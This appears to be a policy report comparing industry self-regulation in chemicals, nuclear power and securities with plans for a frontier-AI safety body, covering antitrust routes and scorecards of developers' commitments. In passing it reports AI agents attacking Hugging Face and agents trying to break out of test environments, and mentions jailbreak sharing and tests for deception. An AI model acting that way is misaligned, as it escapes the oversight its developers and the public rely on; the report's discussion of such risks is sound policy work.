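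The oil spill commission argued that self-policing works as a supplement to government oversight but warned against treating it as a substitute, and it gave two examples of officials doing so. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating coal ash while electric utilities followed a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

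### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the whole chemical industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member must take part, but a company can make chemicals without joining the association.

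The programme's original codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that it could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and no public agency enforced the codes. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so over the codes by the time King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

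The association had invited the public to "track us". PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998) describes how a campaign group tested the offer by phoning 187 member facilities. At 72 of them, callers could not reach anyone to answer their questions.

King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that companies must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and rated a facility a poor performer if it emitted more than predicted.

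Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members' pollution relative to their peers also improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes was about 0.4. The effect is small and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results are therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

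Total emissions followed a similar pattern. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

A company that expects to have trouble cutting pollution may join Responsible Care for advice or political cover, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, even though nobody in Louisiana has pressed for cleaner production. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme is a fairer test, as long as the New Jersey clean-up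 does not itself make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

The published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of those cuts. An earlier version with fewer plants found increases of 7 to 9% in some estimates and no clear effect in others. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

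King and Lenox suggest that membership could make things worse, because outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when both carry the same label, and the bad ones then face less pressure to improve. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), offer some evidence that the label protected the industry. They found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme. An industry body can therefore succeed for its members without doing much for the public, and it may leave the public worse off if it also makes a law less likely.

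The results for accidents were much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used data from the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Members may have tried harder to prevent accidents than to cut pollution because an explosion harms the company itself and is hard to hide, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

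### What outside certification added

The association replaced its codes in the early 2000s and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. More than 250 companies now take part, and each must renew its certificate every three years, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*. Auditors have to visit only 30% of a company's US sites in each three-year cycle, according to *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*, an account by Kuraray, a member company.

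Researchers have found no clear benefit from the change to third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so this study could have missed a modest improvement.

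One likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system. A plant can have documented goals, trained staff and regular reviews and still release as much pollution as before. The Accord's external auditors could have the same problem. An official who wants the audits to change conduct should ask for proof that a control exists and for tests of whether it stops the behaviour it targets.

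### FINRA and the power to exclude

Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In 1938, after the 1929 crash and the scandals that followed, Congress authorised brokers' associations to regulate their members. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

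FINRA uses its own staff to examine member firms. It writes its rules, but the SEC must approve most of them before they take effect. A firm or broker can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. SEC approval and these appeals make FINRA slower than a private association, but they give its decisions legal force.

FINRA's penalties vary widely. Its *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025) lists a $20,000 fine for one small firm, Hoopoe Capital Markets. Another firm took about three months to notice that one of its representatives had gained access to reports containing account numbers for about 8.2 million customers, and FINRA barred the representative from the industry. Customers can check a broker's record because FINRA puts all its formal disciplinary actions in a searchable public database, whereas a reactor's INPO grade is not available to anyone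 outside the nuclear industry.

FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives total fines of $74.2 million for 2025. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary cases that year, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The 2025 fines work out to an average of about $172,000 per case, though some cases carry no fine. FINRA seldom expels a firm, which is the harshest penalty it can impose on one. It expelled 24 firms and barred 517 people in 2016, compared with six firms and 348 people in 2019.

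Critics see the falling numbers as leniency. One analysis, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026), called the 2025 figures a "significant reining-in" of enforcement. Executives of small firms complain instead that FINRA goes after them because they can't afford to fight back. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) also anticipates 2026 operating expenses about 10% below the 2025 budget.

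The fall in cases could also have more innocent explanations. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* notes that a strong stock market produces fewer complaints, that there are fewer firms to police, and that FINRA seems to prefer getting minor problems fixed to punishing them. FINRA's *Key Statistics* adds that the count of formal actions leaves out the many investigations that end informally. An official can't tell from the fall alone whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA has stopped looking for misconduct.

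Bernard Madoff's fraud is stronger evidence of weakness. His brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades, and he had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market. When the fraud collapsed in 2008, FINRA said he had run it through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. The SEC did have that authority but failed to adequately investigate repeated warnings about him, which shows that a public regulator behind an industry body helps only if it follows up what it learns.

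### Features that go with better conduct

No study has isolated the effect of any one feature in the table below, and INPO and FINRA have no comparison groups at all.

| Feature | Where it exists | Evidence that it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors examine how people do the work | INPO, and FINRA to some extent | Reactors ran better under INPO, while certifying management systems had no clear effect in chemicals |
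| A public authority can punish members | INPO and FINRA | Peach Bottom's leadership changed only after the NRC closed the plant |
| Staying out is costly | INPO through insurance, FINRA by law | Every nuclear utility joined, while many chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care |
| One member's failure hurts the others | INPO most, Responsible Care partly | Responsible Care members had fewer accidents, which damage the whole industry's reputation |
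| Outsiders can measure results | Chemicals, through public emissions data | Researchers could show that Responsible Care was not cutting pollution |

AI developers could copy some of these features, but inspecting each other would be harder for them than it was for nuclear utilities. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning much that would help take its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and each would have good reason to keep a rival's staff away from an unreleased model. An AI safety body would probably need to employ its own inspectors, as FINRA does.

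Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, their chief executives can meet more easily, but an industry body would find it harder to expel one of them. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without weakening itself. If an AI body expelled one of the five leading developers, it would lose its influence over a large share of the industry, and the developer could carry on training models. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to do business with the public, and a reactor can't operate without a licence from the NRC. But no US agency licenses frontier models, and reportedly none would oversee the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

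The risks of AI are also less well understood than those of nuclear power. INPO could recruit people who had run reactors for years, and engineers knew how a reactor core overheats. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents that can break out of a test environment, so an inspector could enforce the industry's standard perfectly and still miss the danger.

Even if an AI safety body did improve safety, it would be hard to prove. Regulators can count reactor shutdowns and pounds of toxic chemicals, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a frontier model is. Test results depend on which safeguards the testers switch off, and incident counts depend on what developers notice and report. King and Lenox argue that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies, and warn that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. Gamper-Rabindran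 and Finger add that when nearly all the firms in a concentrated industry join a programme at once, researchers struggle to identify its effect. A government that wants to know whether an AI safety body works should therefore start collecting incident reports in a standard form before the body opens, from developers that don't join as well as from those that do.

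## Setting up a safety body for frontier AI

Most frontier developers already belong to an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it cannot make them do anything. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a second one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write standards for developers to follow. Much of its design is undecided, so governments can still influence it. Competition law also gives governments leverage, because rival companies that agree on how to run their businesses may need official permission.

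### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance safety research and build a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined later, leaving xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

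The member companies control the Forum. Each voting member appoints one director, according to a tax filing republished by the nonprofit-data website Siviq. From July 2023 to June 2024 the Forum took in $2 million in membership dues and spent $1.03 million, about a fifth of it on lawyers. Its budget has probably grown since, but it began very small. Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, spends $1.03 million on compute and infrastructure about every 14 minutes. The Forum's executive director told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

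The Forum's main achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. If Anthropic found a series of prompts that got past several companies' protections against biological misuse, it could send the prompts to the other members, who could test and repair their own models before the method spread.

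Members may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists permitted uses, including designing tests, detecting misuse and fixing a company's own systems. The restriction protects the company that shares a finding, since rivals may not use it to build a better product. It also makes the agreement easier to defend under competition law.

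The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It says this helped companies make their models safer, but it doesn't say how many exchanges took place or describe any specific fix. The channel is private, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used it in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Forum wants to try sharing with non-member developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

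The Frontier Model Forum also publishes guidance, including briefs from early 2025 on the risk thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and on how to report the results of biological safety tests. Members face no penalty for ignoring this guidance.

The Partnership on AI is older and broader. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set it up in 2016, and its members also include universities, charities and news organisations. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large AI models safely. Members from outside industry took part in discussions but could not make a company act on them. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020 because it had not seen the Partnership change how its corporate members behaved.

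### From a federal plan to a private one

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement, a body modelled on FINRA with government backing and industry funding. Experts would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026) dates the proposal to 14 July 2026. A month earlier, the US government had abruptly restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and developers wanted a more predictable process.

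At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the direction, but in June he had argued for a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models.

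The White House considered a regulator to run jointly with industry, and officials drafted an executive order to create it. According to Stan, the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account by 李, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

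The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the Authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work by then. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National.

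Reports conflict on whether the Authority had launched by early December 2026. An official can settle the question by asking for its charter, its list of members and the name of its chief executive. Until the founders can produce these, it is safer to treat the Authority as a plan.

### Nine choices about the Authority's design

The table below summarises the plan as Stan and 李 described it in September.

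| Design choice | What the plan provided | Settled? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Three founders, with Meta and many open-weight developers outside the first evaluations | No |
| Funding | No formula reported | No |
| Board seats for outsiders | Names under discussion for the top posts, but no reported rule on seats | No |
| Power to write rules | Standards for testing, incident reports and earlier safety promises | Purpose only |
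| Access to models | Support for outside testing, with the Authority's own role undecided | No |
| Incident reporting | Common rules for developers' reports | Purpose only |
| Certification of auditors | Qualifications for auditors and audit firms | Purpose only |
| Sanctions | None set out | No |
| A public regulator's powers | Launch without government oversight | Yes, for now |

A small membership makes agreement easier, and three companies with similar problems may speak more frankly than thirty would. The founders also account for about 74% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading developers. Excluding Meta and xAI would leave the other 26% uncovered. Hassabis would include every frontier model, including foreign models and those anyone can download, but exempt start-ups and universities. TechCentral notes that he did not explain how an American body could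 make a Chinese developer submit to testing.

The Authority would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Founders who controlled those benchmarks could choose which rivals had to bear the cost of evaluation. A published capability threshold, with membership open to any developer whose model crosses it, would make this harder.

AFP reported that Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry because the body needs expensive experts and computing power. Public money would make the testers less dependent on the companies they test, but Congress could cut it in any annual budget. A fixed levy would be a reasonable compromise. If the Authority needed $200 million a year and five developers shared the cost equally, a member that got a bad test result could threaten to leave and take $40 million a year with it. Requiring members to pay five years in advance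 would make the threat much weaker. Dividing the bill by computing capacity would favour smaller members, but OpenAI would then pay about $57 million and the Authority would depend on it more.

Directors from member companies know the technology and may be more willing to follow rules they helped write, but independent directors can vote for a rule that costs every member money. Hassabis proposed a majority-independent board of technical experts and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. This would be a large change from the Forum, whose members appoint the directors, but the board would have little independence if the companies could dismiss anyone who voted against them.

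The people under discussion also show how hard independence is to define. Sriram Krishnan, whom the companies have reportedly approached about becoming chief executive, was a White House AI adviser until June 2026. 李 adds that possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people on the list had not been contacted. The field is small and few experts in it have no such ties, so the charter could require independent directors to have no recent pay or shares from a member, and to withdraw from decisions about organisations they have worked with.

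A safety body's rules can be recommendations or binding conditions of membership. Recommendations are quicker to write and easier to correct, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Binding rules prevent a company from dropping a precaution when a competitor gets ahead. The founders reportedly want to turn their earlier, vague voluntary promises into specific standards. How strict those standards are will depend largely on the voting rules. If every company has a veto, the standards will be ones that the least willing member can accept.

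The Authority could test models itself, approve outside laboratories to do so, or rely on CAISI. Some people in the working group think that CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests. A single industry laboratory could buy the necessary computers and test every developer's models with the same methods. It would also hold several rivals' unreleased models, so a leak would be very damaging. A private laboratory can't normally use classified information about weapons, so it would still need CAISI for some tests. If the laboratory and CAISI each want 30 days for testing, they should test at the same time, because a 60-day delay would give the developer more reason to refuse.

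Members could report incidents only to each other, or to a government as well. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a private exchange exposes them to legal reporting duties. The argument serves the Forum's members, who would have to make those reports, but it is sensible for near misses. A developer that has just caught an agent looking for a way out of its test environment should be able to warn others the same day. But after a successful break-in at another company, the victim and the authorities need to know. The Authority could require reports to both members and the government, send them through separate channels, and forbid members from using the private channel to avoid a duty to report to the government.

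Certifying auditors is the most urgent of these tasks. The Accord's signatories need auditors by the end of December, probably before the Authority can certify anyone. Industry experts may be the best judges of whether an auditor understands frontier models, and one national certificate would be simpler than several state ones. But if audited companies control the certificate, they can withhold it from strict auditors. A committee on which the companies have no vote should decide who is certified, and rejected auditors should be able to appeal.

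The mildest sanction is to publish each breach, which costs little and lets customers respond. Members could also agree by contract to pay fines. For example, each could deposit $100 million with the Authority in advance, and an independent panel could take part of it for a serious breach. The Authority would then not have to sue a member to collect a fine. A fine could also deter a developer that could withstand expulsion.

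The remaining choice is how much power to give a public regulator, which could observe meetings, approve rules before they take effect, or overrule decisions. Without a regulator, industry can act faster and political leaders can't use the body against companies they dislike. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. But a regulator would give the rules legal force and could stop members from weakening them. By leaving one out, the founders also gave up some protection from competition law.

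### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that breaks the law can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, and sometimes more, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

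US antitrust law has no general exception for agreements meant to promote safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was harmful. Frontier developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that their race was dangerous.

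The legal risk therefore depends mainly on what developers agree to do. The ratings below are rough because courts have not ruled on frontier AI safety agreements of this kind.

| What developers do together | Legal risk |
| --- | --- |
| Warn one another about a jailbreak or a stolen model | Low |
| Publish a test that any developer may use | Low |
| Require members to pass a test before each release | Moderate, and higher if the test excludes rivals |
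| Exchange launch dates, training plans or prices | High |
| Agree to stop training or delay releases together | High |
| Refuse to deal with a developer that lacks their certificate | High |
| Ask Congress to require a pause | Very low, because the law protects joint petitions to government |

When a developer warns a rival about a jailbreak, the rival learns how to protect its users and can still decide what to sell and when. An agreement on release dates removes that freedom. Customers may have to wait longer for a better model, and the companies may save money by competing less. Developers can still pause separately. If Anthropic delays a model for its own reasons and OpenAI reads about it and does the same, they have not necessarily agreed to anything, but they probably have if their executives settle the dates on a call.

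Safety findings can also reveal commercial plans. Competitors could infer roughly how advanced an unreleased model is from a report that it can write working cyber attacks. The Authority could limit this by having its own staff receive the reports, remove launch dates and training details, and pass on only what other developers need to repair their systems.

A standards body can break the law even if its purpose is legitimate. In the 1970s an employee of a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped produce a letter from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers suggesting that a rival's product was unsafe. The company's salesmen used the letter to discourage the rival's customers, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. A test result from the Authority could do similar damage if a competitor's employee influenced it. Independent testers, published methods and appeals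 would reduce this risk.

Shared standards can also break European competition law if members agree not to exceed them. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. If the Authority's members promised to do no more testing than its standard required, they would be making a comparable agreement. The charter should state that the standard is a minimum and that any member may exceed it.

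FINRA is less exposed to competition law, because courts often set it aside where the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the conduct. But in 1963 the Supreme Court allowed a Texas broker to sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut his direct phone lines without telling him why. The Commission had no power to review that decision, so the exchange could not use the Commission's oversight as a defense. No regulator would review any of the planned Authority's decisions.

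### Six ways to get permission

| Route | Who decides | What the developers gain | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing law | The developers and their lawyers | They can share safety findings immediately | No official assurance |
| Business review | The Justice Department | A statement of whether it intends to challenge a plan | Others can still sue |
| Agency guidance | The Justice Department and FTC | General assurance for the industry | The agencies can withdraw it |
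| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The developers, by filing a notice | A balanced test in court and single damages | No immunity |
| Defense Production Act | The president or a delegate, with the attorney general | A defence against antitrust claims | Close supervision and a link to national defence |
| New exemption | Congress | Immunity for the conduct the statute describes | Needs enough votes |

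Developers made the Forum's agreement under existing law by narrowing the subjects it covers, restricting the uses it allows and hiring lawyers to write the procedures. This works for sharing information about flaws but offers little reassurance to a company that wants to delay a release jointly with other developers.

For a business review, developers describe a plan to the Justice Department, which can reply with a letter saying it doesn't intend to challenge the plan. The letter covers only the conduct described and doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. Reviews can take months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the department and the FTC promised answers within seven days on urgent health projects. The agencies could offer AI developers the same speed after a serious incident.

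Guidance reaches more companies at once. In April 2014 the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats, with proper safeguards, was unlikely to harm competition. They distinguished details of an attack from information about prices, output or business plans. A similar statement on AI could list examples of acceptable sharing, such as a jailbreak report, a warning about an escaped agent or a test method, and explicitly exclude launch dates.

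The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for companies that run joint research projects, such as a shared effort to develop tests for deception. They must notify the Justice Department and FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. Courts must then weigh the project's benefits, and a successful plaintiff recovers its actual losses instead of three times as much. Since 2004 the Act has also covered standards organisations that are open, balance different interests and offer appeals, but not the companies taking part in them. The Act wouldn't cover a simple agreement to hold back products.

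The Defense Production Act goes further, because its section on voluntary agreements lets the government bring competitors together to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that no approach less harmful to competition would reasonably work. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence if someone sues. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Unlike most of the Act's compulsory powers, the section has no expiry date. It is probably the best existing route to a short joint pause after a dangerous discovery, though the government would have to show that the pause served national defence.

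Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for frontier AI. It wrote one for cyber threats in 2015, which allowed companies to exchange threat indicators and defensive measures but kept the ban on price-fixing and boycotts. That law was set to expire after ten years, so anyone relying on it now would need to check that it is still in force. An AI exemption could protect safety reports permanently and let developers pause together only with a named official's approval.

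### Who supports an exemption

The developers' most specific request came in June, when Meserole asked Congress to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies. He did not request an exemption, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying. In September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. That strengthened the case for an exemption, because guidance on sharing jailbreaks would not let them agree on a slower pace.

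Critics suspect that the largest companies want protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to AFP. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to dominant companies writing them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has used the phrase "moat-digging" to describe the suspicion that established companies use safety to keep rivals out. His view matters more than most because his agency would help write any guidance. Zephyr Teachout also suspects that the companies want immunity for collusion.

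The Justice Department has given developers mixed signals. It supported sharing information about cyber threats in 2014, but in December 2024 it and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without a replacement ready. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his scepticism about the developers' motives doesn't mean he opposes guidance.

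Former enforcers have made a similar distinction between sharing information and limiting competition. Bill Baer, who led the department's antitrust division in 2014, said that companies could share threat information without harming competition with proper safeguards in place. Makan Delrahim, who led it from 2017, defended an investigation of carmakers' emissions commitments by arguing that good aims do not excuse collusion. Both were discussing other industries, but their reasoning would support the Forum's agreement and count against a private pact to slow AI development.

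Independent researchers have looked for ways that AI developers can cooperate on safety within the law. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, warned that competition law could obstruct useful safety cooperation unless companies designed it carefully. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers pause related work when one of them finds a dangerous capability, and resume once they have adequate precautions. They identified antitrust law as a major obstacle, but one version of their proposal would largely remove it by making the pause a legal requirement, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

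### What a government can ask for in return

A full exemption could save the Authority's members money. Suppose a developer fails their joint test, loses customers and sues the members for $500 million, with a 10% chance of winning. With triple damages, the expected cost is $150 million. Protecting the project under the research Act would reduce that to $50 million, and a full exemption would remove it. Leaving aside legal fees and any risk of criminal charges, the members should therefore accept conditions costing up to $150 million for the exemption if the project would otherwise be unprotected.

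A government could use this to obtain changes that the founders have not offered, such as:

- membership for any developer that meets a published threshold
- an independent majority on the board
- a government observer, with access to the minutes
- copies of reports on serious incidents
- public reasons for every refusal to certify a model or an auditor

The government should grant permission for a limited period, perhaps two years, and make renewal depend on the Authority's conduct. A permanent exemption would remove this leverage from the start. The government should also list its conditions before the founders finish the charter, because companies will find it harder to give up votes or vetoes once they have them.

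This leverage is greatest over coordinated pauses and compulsory certificates, which carry the most legal risk. It is weak over ordinary sharing of safety findings, since the Forum already shares them under existing law. If the government demands too much, the founders could settle for another forum that shares information but enforces nothing.

Officials can misuse the same power. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, then closed it in early 2020 without taking action. Whatever the department's motive, companies learned that cooperating on a public goal could attract an investigation when the federal government disagreed with that goal. Published criteria and written reasons would make it harder for an administration to clear only the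 safety agreements it likes.

The European Commission also holds this power, because an American exemption would not protect the Authority's members from European competition law if their agreement affected customers in the EU. The Commission could set its own conditions, including places for European developers and a right for members to exceed the common standard. If the US and the EU issued compatible guidance, developers could share urgent findings across the Atlantic without waiting for separate legal advice each time.

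## Checking whether developers keep their commitments

An official who gets a promise from a developer, directly or through an industry body, has to find out whether the developer kept it. Anyone can check some promises using public information, but checking promises about what happens inside the company requires access to its staff and systems.

### From a promise to a score

A fair check has six steps:

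1. Turn the promise into yes-or-no questions, staying close to its wording.
2. Decide what evidence would earn a yes before looking at any company.
3. Collect what is public and ask the developer for the rest.
4. Have two people score separately and then settle their differences.
5. Send the developer the draft, with two weeks to correct mistakes.
6. Publish the scores, the evidence and the developer's reply.

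Take the Accord's duty to engage an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The auditor's work has to cover monitoring and detection as well as the controls themselves, as The National Law Review notes. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators and said that they supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On the published terms, an official might give OpenAI these provisional scores:

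| Question | Evidence that earns a yes | OpenAI, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has it signed an agreement with an outside auditor or evaluator? | Confirmation from both sides | Yes |
| Does the work cover how the company monitors its models? | A written scope | Yes |
| Does it cover safeguards against biological and chemical misuse? | A written scope | Not shown |
| Is every evaluator independent of the company? | A list of payments, shares and other business ties | Not shown |
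| Will a board committee see every evaluator's full findings? | Written terms | Shown for one of the four |

OpenAI might reply that other specialists already test its safeguards against biological misuse. If it sent the contract, the third answer would change to yes. The developer should be able to correct facts in this way but not block publication.

Checkers need to record "not shown" separately from "no". Suppose they ask 30 questions about a developer's commitments and find 15 yeses, 3 noes and 12 questions with no evidence either way. The developer has kept between 50% and 90% of its commitments. Publishing both figures is fairer than choosing one, and it gives the developer a reason to disclose more, because only evidence of compliance can raise the lower figure.

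### What the scorecards found

The most thorough check of this kind covers the 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest.

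The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple, which signed last, did worst with 13%. The researchers initially disagreed on about seven questions per company, so small gaps, such as the one question between OpenAI and Anthropic, mean little.

Results varied even more between promises. Companies averaged 92% on marking audio and images that AI had generated, but many earned those points automatically because they made no such products. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Companies averaged only about 20% on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The study gives both 17% and 23% for this average, apparently because it counts the software company Palantir as a complete failure in the first figure and a complete success in the second.

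Vague wording made some points easy to earn. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. None of the companies earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. This gap doesn't show that joining the Forum improved anyone's conduct, because its members are large companies that publish a lot. Most of them also signed the commitments in the first round, when the White House was negotiating with companies whose practices may already have matched them. Wang and colleagues suspect that early signatories in general already had practices that matched the commitments.

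The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more broadly how responsibly nine companies develop AI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

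The table compares the two studies' results for the six companies that signed the Accord.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: share of 2023 promises with public evidence | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |

Meta's scores of 67% in one study and D+ in the other are consistent. Companies promised little in 2023, so a company could keep most of its promises and still fall well short of what safety experts consider adequate. An official who reported only the 67% would make a weak agreement look successful.

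Other reviewers concentrate on developers' safety frameworks. The research group SaferAI rates whether a framework identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, ties them to safeguards and makes someone responsible. In July 2025 it gave the five leading developers between 18% and 35%, though it has since updated its ratings. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and gave Anthropic the best grade, a B-. They complained that the frameworks often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. METR's December 2025 comparison lists the components that developers' policies have in common. It shows what companies promised but doesn't test whether companies kept those promises.

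### What public documents can't show

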